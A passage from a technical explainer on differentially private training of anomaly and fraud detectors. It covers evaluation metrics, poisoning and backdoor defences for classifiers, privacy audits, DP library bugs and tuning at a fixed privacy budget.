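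The theorem can't explain this result. Even at a noise of 50, which stopped the model from converging properly, ε is more than ten times too large for the bound to be positive. The simpler bound doesn't help either, since 6,000 letters at ε = 0.14 make cε equal to 840. The noise also didn't hide the letters' signal. By the signal-to-noise ratio for DP-SGD, 6,000 records with a shared pattern could build up a signal about 270 times the noise over the run, and 600 copies of one letter could build up about 27 times the noise.

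Underfitting is a more likely explanation. Networks tend to learn the most common patterns first, and the noisy model may never have learned anything beyond the digits. If so, stopping ordinary training early might have improved detection as much, but Du and colleagues compared the noisy models only with the same network trained without noise for the full 60 passes.

Du and colleagues used labels to find the best noise level, but a builder whose contaminated data is unlabelled can't do that. A poor choice can weaken detection, since the noise level that is best at 10% contamination is among the worst at 0.1%. Their private training also took up to 80 times as long per pass as non-private training, a much larger slowdown than the few extra seconds per round in the heartbeat study.

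### Server logs with no contamination

The second experiment used real logs from Hadoop, a system that stores files across many computers. The baseline was DeepLog, which raises an alert when the next event is not among the k it predicted as most likely. Du and colleagues trained it with and without DP-SGD on 4,855 normal sessions and tested it on 553,366 normal and 16,838 abnormal ones.

| | Missed anomalies | False alarms | F1 from these counts |
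|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog, as first published | 619 | 833 | 0.957 |
| With noise 1, k = 18 | 383 | 762 | 0.966 |
| With noise 0.25, k = 15 | 123 | 1,040 | 0.966 |

Noise of 1 reduced both kinds of error. Noise of 0.25 cut the missed anomalies by 80% but added 207 false alarms. Du and colleagues argue that the extra false alarms are worth accepting because an administrator can check them, while a missed anomaly may go unnoticed until something worse happens. The total number of errors fell by about a fifth in both cases. The gain looks larger against Du and colleagues' own runs of DeepLog, which had F1 scores between 0.904 and 0.938, but the published figures are the fairer comparison. The two private results are also the best of many combinations of noise and k, selected by their scores on the test data.

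Every training session in this experiment was normal, so it doesn't test the argument about contamination. Noise may have helped by reducing overfitting to a small training set. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) describes the same effect in simple classifiers. Private models beat ordinary ones on some datasets that had about as many records as features, because the ordinary models had overfitted.

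The setting with the fewest missed anomalies also gives very little privacy. At a noise multiplier of 0.25, one log record can contribute four times the noise's standard deviation at every step that includes it. After 100 passes, ε is probably in the hundreds.

### Clipping against planted records

In a backdoor attack, someone deliberately contaminates the training data with records that carry a small mark and a false label, so that the finished model mislabels anything with that mark. Du and colleagues flipped four pixels in the corner of some digit images and labelled each as the next digit up. With 1% of the images altered, an ordinary classifier gave marked images the false label 97% of the time. Clipping gradients without adding noise cut this to 0.35%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.0% to 97.8%. Clipping also made the planted images easier to detect from their loss, raising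 AUPRC from 0.27 to 0.92. Adding noise raised AUPRC by at most another 0.03, and only at noise levels too low to give a meaningful ε.

Other researchers found the same for clipping. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), clipping to a norm of 0.1 without noise cut the success rate of an attack with a single planted record from 50% to 21%.

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, tested DP without clipping. They trained private classifiers by adding noise to the training objective, planted five mislabelled copies of one test image, and measured how far the loss on that image rose above its clean value. At ε = 2 the rise was typically 9 times as large as in an undefended model, and at ε = 0.5 it was 27 times as large. Part of that rise is the ordinary damage from noise, but a detector suffers that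 damage too. They concluded that DP is not itself a defence, and that earlier successes with DP-SGD probably came from clipping. Clipping without noise was not a reliable defence either, as it beat ordinary training in only 45–60% of cases at the three best clipping norms.

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, are more positive about noise. In their tests on photographs, more noise made backdoors less successful, though the clipping norm and the optimiser also mattered a lot. When the planted records made up 10% of one class, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept the attack's success rate to at most 1%, with an accuracy of 88.7% compared with 91.2% for the undefended model. However, their best overall trade-off came from a vote among 200 separately trained models, with no noise and with answers discarded if they lacked strong agreement.

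These studies concern classifiers, where a planted record needs a false label to do harm. An autoencoder trains without labels, so a fraudulent record hidden in its training data does harm just by being easy to learn. Clipping should still help, but the digit experiment suggests it isn't enough when anomalies are common.

Robustness to bad training data also doesn't extend to inputs that an attacker alters after training. For small two-layer networks, Xu and Chen proved that DP-SGD tends to raise the loss on such inputs, because the noise makes the parameters grow and the network learns irrelevant detail. Noise also makes a hostile data supplier harder to detect, since small changes to the data become hard to tell from randomness.

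### Robust training without noise

Someone who only needs a detector to tolerate contaminated training data has better options than DP. *RoCA* (2025) sorts them into three families. Some methods let a share of the training records fall outside the boundary of normal behaviour. Others drop or down-weight suspicious records and retrain. The third family, latent outlier exposure, uses suspicious records as examples of anomalies. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) treats a method of the third type as the state of the art, particularly for tabular data such as payments.

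Methods designed to tolerate contaminated training data can perform very well. Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, compared each image with many small random samples of the training set and trained further only on the images that looked clean. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.992 on photographs of manufactured parts when 40% of the training data was contaminated. However, most robust methods require the exact share of anomalies in advance, according to *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026). That paper's method avoids this by tracking how quickly the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each record in the first few training passes.

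*ODIM* (2023) also relies on models learning common records first. It stops training early and uses the loss as the anomaly score. *ALTBI* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) improved on it by ignoring the 8% of records with the highest loss in each batch and steadily increasing the batch size. It trains for only 90 steps and had the best average AUROC of the methods compared on 57 datasets.

The claim that DP improves detection has narrowed since 2019. The 2022 survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* repeated it and called for research on when it holds. In 2024, Ezzeddine and colleagues found that DP significantly lowered accuracy, by an amount that depended on the dataset and the detector. The 2026 heartbeat study found only losses. The best evidence that strong noise itself helps is still the digit experiment, in which 5–10% of the training data were anomalies of the same kind as those in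 the test.

A bank that needs DP can combine it with robust training. Cho and colleagues trained detectors with DP-SGD on 20 tabular datasets until ε reached 10, and found that their two techniques improved detection. But the bank can't simply clean its data before running DP-SGD, because one payment can change which others the cleaning step removes, and the stated ε doesn't account for that.

Dropping records within each batch causes a smaller version of the same problem. If the cut-off is the 92nd percentile of the batch's losses, adding one payment can add its gradient to the sum and remove another payment's. The sum can then change by 2C instead of C, so the same ε needs twice the noise. A cut-off that doesn't depend on the other records in the batch avoids the extra noise, provided the bank sets it without looking at the raw data.

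## Measuring the detection lost and the privacy gained

A bank that trains a detector under DP needs to measure the detection lost and the privacy gained at more than one value of ε, because the loss doesn't grow steadily as ε falls. When Farrand and colleagues trained smile detectors on photographs that were 30% men, DP widened the accuracy gap between women and men by 5.1 percentage points at ε = 16.2 and by 5.2 points at the stricter ε = 4.98. With only 0.1% men, DP widened the gap by 19 points at ε = 16.2 and by 52 points at ε = 4.98.

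A useful evaluation measures detection at several values of ε and plots the results as a curve. Both axes can mislead, because overall detection scores barely change when a detector stops catching the rarest anomalies, and ε alone leaves out most of what determines the privacy protection.

### What overall scores hide

Suppose the bank scores 1,000,000 transactions, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its ordinary detector catches 800 of the frauds. It also raises false alerts on 0.1% of the legitimate transactions, or 999. A private version still catches 800 frauds, but the noise raises its false-positive rate to 0.5%, or 4,995 false alerts. Accuracy, the share of transactions that the detector classifies correctly, falls only from 99.88% to 99.48%. Precision falls from 44% to 14%, so investigators check about seven alerts for each fraud they find instead of about two.

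Accuracy hides this because legitimate transactions dominate it. A program that never raises an alert has an accuracy of 99.9%, which beats both detectors.

The AUROC has a similar weakness. The table assumes that scores for frauds and for legitimate transactions each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, which is enough to calculate the full curves.

| | Without noise | With noise |
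|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.88% | 99.48% |
| AUROC | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| AUPRC | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Precision at 80% recall | 44% | 14% |
| Recall within the top 1,800 alerts | 80% | 64% |

The AUPRC falls by a quarter, while the AUROC changes by 0.005. The last row matters most to a fraud team that can check only 1,800 transactions, because the team would catch about 160 fewer frauds.

Precision also depends on how common frauds are in the test data. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate π,

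precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Researchers often remove ordinary records from a dataset to make the anomalies less rare. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over to real use, but precision and the AUPRC do not. The private detector above has a precision of 14% at a base rate of 0.1%, but its precision would be 99.7% on test data where 65% of the records are attacks.

### What to report

The AUPRC at the real base rate and the recall at a fixed number of alerts are fair measures of the detector's overall performance, but the builder also needs recall for each type of anomaly. Suppose 950 of 1,000 frauds are card testing and 50 are account takeovers, and the ordinary detector catches 80% of each. If noise makes it miss every takeover and changes nothing else, overall recall drops only from 80% to 76%.

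Each private result needs a baseline trained without noise on the same data, with as much tuning. A trivial baseline is just as useful. For example, the heartbeat autoencoders trained at ε = 1 probably did no better than scoring each recording by its distance from the average recording.

Private training is random, so two models trained with the same ε can differ noticeably. Suppose five runs have an average AUPRC of 0.56 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the average is then 0.51 to 0.61, and ten runs with the same spread would narrow it to 0.53 to 0.59. After five runs, a gap of 0.03 between two methods could easily be due to chance. But the bank will install only one model, and that model could easily have an AUPRC of 0.50 or 0.62, so the spread between runs is worth reporting as well as the average.

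More runs don't help if the test data contain few anomalies. A detector that catches 16 of 20 account takeovers has a recall of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%.

### Attacks that disappear

Homayoun (2026), in *Differential Privacy for Security Telemetry*, followed most of these rules and found a failure that overall scores would not have shown. Homayoun also reviewed earlier work and found that most papers on private intrusion detection rely mainly on accuracy or an overall F1.

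The detector was a random forest of 100 decision trees that sorted network connections into normal traffic and several kinds of attack. Homayoun scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1, then added Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each feature of the training records, but not the test records. Noisy values below 0 were set to 0, and those above 1 were set to 1. The forest's settings and the split between training and test data stayed fixed while ε varied from 0.1 to 10, with ten random seeds at each value.

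Homayoun reported both micro-F1 and macro-F1. Micro-F1 pools all the records, so it equals accuracy when each record belongs to exactly one class. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual classes, so a class with 100 records counts as much as one with 100,000.

On UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark in which attacks such as shellcode and worms are very rare, micro-F1 stayed comparatively high. Macro-F1 dropped sharply at small ε and was still below the noise-free baseline at ε = 10. Recall for the least frequent attack classes was zero at every ε in all ten runs.

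A second benchmark, CICIDS2017, gave a similar but less extreme result. The forest kept fairly high recall for normal traffic (300,000 records), denial-of-service attacks (251,712) and port scans (158,804). Recall was much lower for password guessing (13,832), web attacks (2,180) and bots (1,956), and in some cases it was near zero at small ε.

DP itself doesn't force this loss. By group privacy, a private method needs at least 29 examples at ε = 0.1 to react reliably to a pattern, and password guessing had nearly 14,000 examples. The loss more likely comes from adding noise directly to the feature values. At ε = 1, noise of scale 1 moves a feature value of 0.5 to 0 or 1 in 61% of cases. Even at ε = 10, the average error is a tenth of the feature's range. A few huge transfers can stretch the range of a feature such as bytes sent, so that most connections have values near zero and an attack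 differs from normal traffic by far less than a tenth of the range. Homayoun acknowledges that adding noise in training, or at another stage, could give a different trade-off.

The guarantee was also weaker than the ε on the axis suggests. The noise gives ε per feature, so by the composition rule a record with about 40 features, roughly the number in UNSW-NB15, has a total of about 40ε. The points marked ε = 1 and ε = 10 therefore have totals of about 40 and 400. The attack labels got no noise. Homayoun's detector therefore lost its rarest attacks without giving the records much formal protection.

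The forest may have learned something about these attacks even though its recall on them is zero. A forest normally assigns each record to the most likely class, so it seldom predicts a very rare one. The AUPRC for each class would show whether worms still scored higher than normal traffic, in which case a lower threshold could recover some of them.

### Detection scores and explanations

Ezzeddine and colleagues also added noise directly to the training data, but trained their detectors, an isolation forest and a local outlier factor, without labels. The table gives the AUROC with Laplace noise.

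| Detector and data | No DP | ε = 5 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest, mammography | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Isolation forest, thyroid | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Isolation forest, bank | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Local outlier factor, mammography | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Local outlier factor, thyroid | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
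| Local outlier factor, bank | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The isolation forest lost nearly all its ability to detect anomalies in the thyroid data even at ε = 5, the weakest privacy setting. Ezzeddine and colleagues conclude that the local outlier factor tolerates noise better, perhaps because it compares each record only with its neighbours. The mammography results support this conclusion. On the other two datasets, the local outlier factor was close to random guessing before noise was added, so it had little detection ability to lose.

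The last row is hard to believe. At ε = 0.01, Laplace noise has a scale of 100 times the sensitivity, which should hide the data entirely. Perhaps the noise was small compared with the range of some features, for example because their values were large. If so, those features had far less protection than ε = 0.01 should give.

The published precision figures are too high to be the share of alerts that are real anomalies. At ε = 0.01, the isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.53 on the mammography dataset, where 2.3% of the records are anomalies, so its precision should have been a few percent. The reported precision is 84%, which may be an average over both classes.

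Noise also changed how much each feature contributed to the detectors' scores. Ezzeddine and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a record's score among its features, to explain the scores before and after adding noise. They compared the explanations by cosine distance, which is 0 if two explanations give the features the same relative weights, about 1 if they are unrelated, and 2 if they are opposite. The distance came close to 1 for the isolation forest at ε = 0.01, but for the local outlier factor it stayed below about 0.3 on average even at that ε.

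Even when the private and non-private detectors flag the same payment, their explanations may differ. For example, the payment's amount may be the reason given by the non-private detector but not by the private one. If staff rely on explanations, the evaluation should measure how much the explanations change.

### What an ε claim has to state

In NIST's guidelines, Near and colleagues warn that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if their δ differs. They add that even the same ε and δ mean different things for different units of privacy.

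The bank that trained for 10,000 steps on 60,000 payments could make a complete statement. The right-hand column shows what would change if the same training run were described under other choices.

| Part of the claim | The bank's statement | Effect of another choice |
|---|---|---|
| ε and δ | ε = 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵ | About 0.98 at δ = 10⁻³, or 1.47 at δ = 10⁻⁷ |
| Unit of privacy | One payment | For a customer with 50 payments, group privacy gives 63, which is no protection |
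| Neighbouring datasets | Add or remove one payment | Up to 2.52 if one payment takes a different value |
| Accountant | Moments accountant | 9.34 with strong composition |
| Tuning runs | None on these payments | 12.6 for ten such runs under plain addition |
| What the guarantee covers | The finished model | The alert threshold needs its own ε if the bank sets it from the same payments |

As the first row shows, a vendor can bring the reported ε below 1 without changing the model, just by raising δ to 10⁻³. But with 60,000 payments, a program with δ = 10⁻³ could publish an average of 60 of them in full.

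δ also complicates comparisons between types of noise. Min and Oh (2026), in *The ε Dilemma Balancing Privacy and Utility in Differential Privacy*, compared Laplace and Gaussian noise on six classification datasets. Laplace noise generally kept models more useful at ε between about 6 and 15, while Gaussian noise gave stronger protection at lower budgets and cost more performance. Gaussian noise needs a δ above zero and Laplace noise doesn't, so the same ε is not the same guarantee for both.

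Published privacy figures often leave out the tuning runs. A bank that tries ten settings on real payments and keeps the best has used those payments ten times, even if it deletes the other nine models. Adding up the privacy losses of all ten runs probably overstates the total. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) attacked the tuning process directly and measured much less leakage than existing theory allowed for. A privacy claim should still give the number of runs and the rule used to combine their privacy losses.

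### Attacking a detector to test its ε

Everything in the table is a calculation, and the calculation assumes correct code. An audit checks the claim by attacking the program. It uses the fact that DP limits every membership inference attack. If an attack recognises a record's presence with probability h and wrongly reports it with probability f, then (ε, δ)-DP requires

h ≤ e^ε · f + δ.

Turned around, this gives a lower bound on the true ε:

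ε ≥ ln((h − δ) / f).

The auditor invents a record and trains the detector many times, half of the time with the record in the data and half without it. The auditor then runs an attack that predicts whether each model was trained on the record. For an autoencoder, the attack can simply check whether the record has a low reconstruction error.

Suppose the attack reports the record in 300 of 1,000 models that trained on it and in 10 of 1,000 that didn't. The estimated lower bound on ε is ln(0.3/0.01) = 3.4. To allow for chance, the auditor uses the low end of the first rate's 95% interval, 27.2%, and the high end of the second's, 1.8%, which reduces the bound to 2.7. A vendor who claimed ε = 1 for this detector is almost certainly wrong.

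The number of training runs limits the ε an audit can establish. Even a perfect attack on 1,000 models trained with a given record and 1,000 trained without it can only establish an ε of about 5.6. A low audited ε doesn't prove that a detector is private, because a better attack might reveal a higher one. The true ε lies between the audited value and the calculated one, so a plot of detection against privacy is most informative when it includes both.

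Training a large network thousands of times for an audit is rarely practical. In 2023 Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski proposed a way to audit a single training run. The auditor flips a coin for each of many records to decide whether to train on it or hold it out. After training, the auditor guesses the coin flips from the model's behaviour, and can skip the uncertain ones. With δ close to 0, a training algorithm with ε = 1 allows at most 73% correct guesses on average. If 90 of 100 guesses are right, ε is probably at least 1.5. The coin flips also prevent a common mistake in membership tests, in which the held-out records come from a different source and the attack detects the source instead of membership.

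### Why outliers are the hardest records to protect

An audit with typical records will usually find little leakage, because the records that models leak are often outliers. In the bank's DP-SGD run, a payment whose gradient reaches the clipping norm at every step has an ε of about 0.94 under the normal approximation. An ordinary payment whose gradient never exceeds a fifth of that norm contributes at most a fifth as much relative to the noise, so its ε is at most about 0.16. The official guarantee is the same for both payments, but only the outlier's ε is close to it.

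The records that lose the most detection under DP therefore also tend to keep the least privacy. An average over all customers hides both problems. A builder who reports recall for each type of anomaly should also report the attack's success on the most exposed records, and should plant extreme records in the audit. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) chose test records that included values outside the range of the data and numbers near the largest a computer can store.

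### Errors in the libraries

Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source DP libraries and found 13 violations of the promised guarantee. Their tool tests the running code rather than attacking finished models. It runs a program on one dataset, records every point at which the program adds noise, then runs it on a neighbouring dataset while replaying the same noisy results. Any step that doesn't use the raw data should behave identically both times. The tool also checks whether the values going into each noise step differ by more than the declared sensitivity.

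Suppose a program counts records, doubles the count, and adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. Before noise, the value is 6 with three records and 8 with four. The difference is 2, so the program adds half the noise it needs. Comparing the two values takes two runs, while an attack on the outputs might take thousands and still wouldn't locate the mistake.

| Library | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
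| SmartNoise SDK | Computes a covariance from the original data after preparing a capped copy | An outlier can shift the result by more than the noise covers |
| Diffprivlib | Takes the list of classes from the training labels | The model reveals whether a rare class occurs at all |
| dpmm | Takes the range of each feature from the data | One extreme value changes the range |
| MOSTLY AI | Charges one ε for two noisy releases | The true cost can be 2ε |
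| Synthcity | Can compute a noise scale of zero | The program publishes an exact value |
| Opacus | Divides the update by a number that depends on the dataset's size | The updates can reveal that size |

The first three errors expose the records that anomaly detection is meant to find. If one payment in a bank's data carries the label "insider fraud", a classifier built with Diffprivlib's logistic regression would include that class, and everyone who receives the model would learn that such a case exists. The builder can avoid this by setting the list of classes and the range of every feature without looking at the data.

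Many libraries also mishandled infinite values and NaN, the code computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Comparisons with NaN usually return false, so a NaN can get past a step that caps large values. Of the libraries tested, only Google's DP library consistently handled such inputs correctly. Faulty sensors and broken software produce these values, so a detector for faulty sensors will often receive them.

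Cebere and colleagues found no violations in several libraries, including OpenDP, Google's, and JAX Privacy. They stopped auditing each program at its first bug, so the ones that failed may contain more. Near and colleagues compare writing DP code with writing cryptography and advise using existing libraries where possible. The audit supports that advice only for libraries that outsiders have tested.

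### The divisor in DP-SGD

The error in Opacus occurs in the last part of a DP-SGD update, where the program divides the noisy sum of gradients by a batch size. The standard analysis covers only the sum, so its guarantee can fail when the program calculates the divisor from the data.

Wang and colleagues show in their corrected analysis of DP-SGD that dividing by a different number changes the size of the noise in every coordinate of the update. One coordinate gives almost no information about that size, but a network has thousands or millions of coordinates, which together can give much more.

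Recent versions of Opacus divide the noisy gradient sum by the number of records times the sampling rate, rounded down. If the bank uses this rule with a rate of 1%, the divisor is 600 for 60,000 payments and 599 for 59,999, so removing one payment makes the noise in the update 0.17% larger. An attacker who can subtract the gradients can estimate the noise's size from the network's 70,000 coordinates to within about 0.27% in one step and about 0.03% after 100 steps, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. For most dataset sizes, removing one record doesn't change the rounded number, and the standard guarantee then holds.

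Wang and colleagues also audited four published training methods that use a data-dependent divisor, and all four leaked more than the standard analysis allows. These audits covered a single training step on datasets of four and five images, the setting where the leak is largest. For realistic dataset sizes, the evidence is a mathematical bound. Their analysis is exact only when every batch contains all the data. With ordinary sampling, the guarantee they can derive for most of these methods is noticeably weaker than the claimed one, even at 60,000 records, but they do not show that a real attacker could exploit the gap.

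Cebere and colleagues were less worried about large datasets. In an earlier audit of Opacus, they measured an ε of about 2.5 on a small dataset where the library reported 1.2, but found no such gap on large ones. The two findings are compatible because that audit used models with few outputs, and in Wang and colleagues' analysis the leak grows with the number of outputs.

In practice an attacker would have to know nearly everything about the other records. The builder can easily fix the problem by choosing a divisor such as 600 in advance and writing it into the code.

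### Repeating the audit

Audits are becoming quick enough to run routinely. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) replaces a fixed number of samples with a running score. The test runs the program on two neighbouring datasets, compares the outputs pair by pair, and multiplies the score after each pair by a number above or below 1, depending on whether the outputs differ more than the claimed ε allows. If the claim is true, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the auditor can check after every pair and stop as soon as the score reaches 20.

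The test found violations with a few hundred samples, whereas earlier methods needed 50,000. For DP-SGD, it found them in less than one training run. The auditor must choose the two datasets beforehand, so the test can miss a bug that affects only a kind of record the auditor did not plant.

A detector's code changes after the first audit. If a bank tests its detector for privacy violations every month and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Stricter tests would solve this but need far more samples. In *Monitoring Violations of Differential Privacy over Time*, Askin, Kutta and Dette (2025) instead run a small test in each period and combine the recent results. They do this for every possible number of past periods, so they can catch a large violation immediately and a small one after several rounds. A single threshold limits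 the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

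## Tuning the detector at a fixed privacy budget

Once a bank can measure detection and privacy, it has to choose an ε and build the best detector that ε allows. It should write down the recall it needs before training, or it may accept whatever recall it gets.

### Choosing the ε

1. The bank states the recall it needs at the number of alerts its staff can check. Suppose the fraud team can check 1,800 of every million payments and has to catch at least 70% of frauds.
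2. It fixes the largest ε it would accept, because a sweep that goes high enough will often find some ε that works.
3. It trains a detector without noise. If that detector misses the target, a private one probably will too.
4. It trains private detectors at several values of ε, with several random seeds at each.
5. It takes the smallest ε at which nearly every run meets the target.

Suppose five runs at each ε give these results.

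| ε | Average recall in the top 1,800 | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 30% |
| 1 | 58% | 51% |
| 2 | 71% | 64% |
| 4 | 76% | 73% |
| No noise | 80% | 79% |

At ε = 2 the average meets the target, but one run caught only 64% of frauds. The bank should choose ε = 4 if that is below its ceiling.

Running the sweep on the real payments uses privacy budget. Twenty private runs at these settings total ε = 37.5 under plain addition, so the sweep should run on public or simulated payments. If nothing suitable exists, the bank can train once at each ε, doubling ε each time and stopping at the first success. The runs then add up to less than twice the last ε. But the stopping point depends on the data, so the bank learns the total only afterwards. Researchers call this an ex-post guarantee, and *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) gives a tuning algorithm that supports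 it.

If no acceptable ε meets the target, more data is the best remedy. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) reports that ε = 4 requires a noise multiplier of 0.85 with 50,000 images but only 0.72 with 100,000, at the same batch size and number of passes. If the guarantee protects customers, the bank needs data from more customers rather than more months of payments from the same ones.

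The bank can also make the task coarser, for example by flagging shops with unusual weekly totals instead of single payments. It can add noise during training instead of to every feature, which usually does less damage. If none of this works, it should keep the detector in-house.

### Clipping norm, batch size and steps

The earlier batch of 600 payments contained three frauds with gradients of length 20 and 597 ordinary payments with gradients of length 0.2. The noise multiplier is 4.

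| Clipping norm | Noise in any one direction | Total pull of the frauds | Total pull of the ordinary payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 119 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 119 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 119 |

The frauds' pull is 0.75 times the noise in every row, so changing the clipping norm doesn't make them easier to distinguish from the noise. A higher norm gives them a larger share of the update, but it also obscures the ordinary pattern. An autoencoder that learns only ordinary behaviour should do best with a norm close to the typical length of an ordinary gradient, which the builder can estimate on public data. In *Training with Differential Privacy* (2024), which tests a variant of DP-SGD, a norm of 1 beat 0.1 in most experiments, but at ε = 0.5 one model was 4 points more accurate with 0.1.

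The batch size, noise multiplier and number of steps have to be set together. The table compares batch sizes for the bank's 60,000 payments, with 100 passes over the data, a clipping norm of 1 and ε fixed at 0.94 under the normal approximation. The last column is the signal from 300 similar frauds over the whole run, divided by the noise.

| Batch size | Steps | Noise multiplier | Noise in each average gradient | Signal-to-noise ratio |
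|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100,000 | 1.4 | 0.024 | 67 |
| 600 | 10,000 | 4.0 | 0.0067 | 75 |
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 12.5 | 0.0021 | 76 |

A larger batch makes each step less noisy but allows fewer steps, and the two effects nearly cancel. A small batch does worse only once its noise multiplier gets close to 1.

Published advice on batch size conflicts. According to *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025), recent experiments generally favour large batches. But in *Training with Differential Privacy*, accuracy on one network fell from 97.67% to 93.51% as the batch grew from 256 to 2,048, probably because the larger batches left too few steps. A builder can start with a noise multiplier of 2 or more and enough steps to train a model well on a public dataset of similar size. Comparing batch sizes fairly requires recalculating the noise multiplier for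 each one. Otherwise, as *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) shows, smaller batches use less of the privacy budget for the same number of passes over the data.

Some methods spend the privacy budget unevenly over training. Huang and Xie (2025), in *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD*, used less noise and a higher clipping norm early on, when accuracy on rare classes rises fastest. On 10,015 skin images, they report overall accuracy 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with an earlier adaptive method, but most of the images show ordinary moles, which dominate that measure. Their δ of 10⁻³ is too large for 10,000 images, and they tuned the schedule on the same images without counting the tuning against the privacy budget.

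### Model size, public data and bins

A smaller model receives less noise in total. Cutting the heartbeat autoencoder from 1.4 million parameters to 14,000 would make the noise vector a tenth as long at the same noise multiplier. The smaller model could represent less, but a private model often can't use the extra capacity.

Pretraining on public data has a similar benefit. The builder trains the whole network on public records, then retrains only the last layer on private ones. The public stage uses no privacy budget, and the private stage adds noise to far fewer parameters. This works only if the public records resemble the private ones. For example, a detector pretrained on another country's payments may treat local habits as anomalies.

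Detectors that count records need coarse bins. If the bank sorts 60,000 payments into 10 ranges of amount and 24 hours of the day, the 240 cells hold an average of 250 payments each. At ε = 0.1 the average error in a count is 10, or 4% of the average cell. With 100 ranges and 1,440 minutes there are 144,000 cells, most of them empty, and the noise is much larger than the counts. Bins that are too wide hide anomalies among ordinary records, so the choice of edges matters. The bank should fix them in advance, for example at £10, £100 and £1,000, because calculating edges from the data's own percentiles uses privacy budget.

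### Paying for the search

Tuning runs on private data count towards the total ε, and the simplest way to avoid this is to choose the settings without that data. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) separates the privacy loss of the search from that of the final training run. Settings derived only from the privacy parameters and the network's design add nothing to ε.

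If the bank has to search on real payments, it can use private selection. It draws the number of runs at random, picks a random setting for each run, and publishes only the best model. When each run satisfies pure ε-DP, the whole search can satisfy 3ε-DP, according to *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024). For training with Gaussian noise, *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) quotes the bound

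ε ≈ 1.5μ² + 3μ·√(2 ln(1/(rδ))),

where μ is the ratio of sensitivity to noise for one run and 1/r is the average number of runs. The table applies it to the bank's μ of 0.254 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and compares it with composing all the runs under the normal approximation.

| Number of runs | Composing every run | Private selection with that average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | – |
| 10 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 4.4 |

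Careful composition uses less of the privacy budget than private selection for ten runs, and it lets the bank keep all ten models, but private selection is far better for a hundred runs. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* notes that ordinary accounting often gives a tighter privacy bound when the number of candidates is moderate.

Private selection requires each run's score to be private too, because it comes from real records. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) also assumes that the settings for one run don't depend on the results of earlier ones. An engineer who adjusts the settings after seeing each result breaks this assumption.

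### Setting the threshold and checking recall

If only the fraud team sees the alerts, the bank doesn't need a threshold from the training data. It can rank new payments and send the team the top 1,800 in every million.

A detector on a shop terminal needs a fixed threshold, but setting it at an exact percentile of private scores would break the privacy guarantee. If the bank lists 1,024 candidate thresholds in advance, it can choose one by binary search, using ten noisy counts of how many held-out payments score above a candidate. At a total ε of 0.5, each count gets ε = 0.05 and has an average error of 20 payments. With a million held-out payments and a target of 1,800 alerts, that error is about 1% of the target. With 60,000 payments, the target is 108 alerts and the error is 19%.

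The model must already be private, so that one held-out payment changes each count by at most 1. If the bank assigns each customer to either training or threshold-setting without looking at their data, that customer's payments affect only one step, so the two εs aren't added together.

Checking recall accurately takes little of the privacy budget when there are many labelled frauds. At ε = 0.5, the noise adds an average error of 2 to the count of frauds caught. With 1,000 labelled frauds, that is an error of 0.2 percentage points in recall, but for a type with only 50 cases it is 4 points.

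### Which remedies for rare classes stay private

A classifier trained on 300 frauds and 999,700 legitimate payments can do well on its training objective by ignoring the frauds. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the usual remedies are compatible with DP.

Oversampling copies the rare records until the classes are equal in size. The bank would have to include each fraud 3,333 times, so one fraud could affect training 3,333 times as much. By Rosenblatt and colleagues' bound, an algorithm that is private at ε = 1 then guarantees only ε = 3,333.

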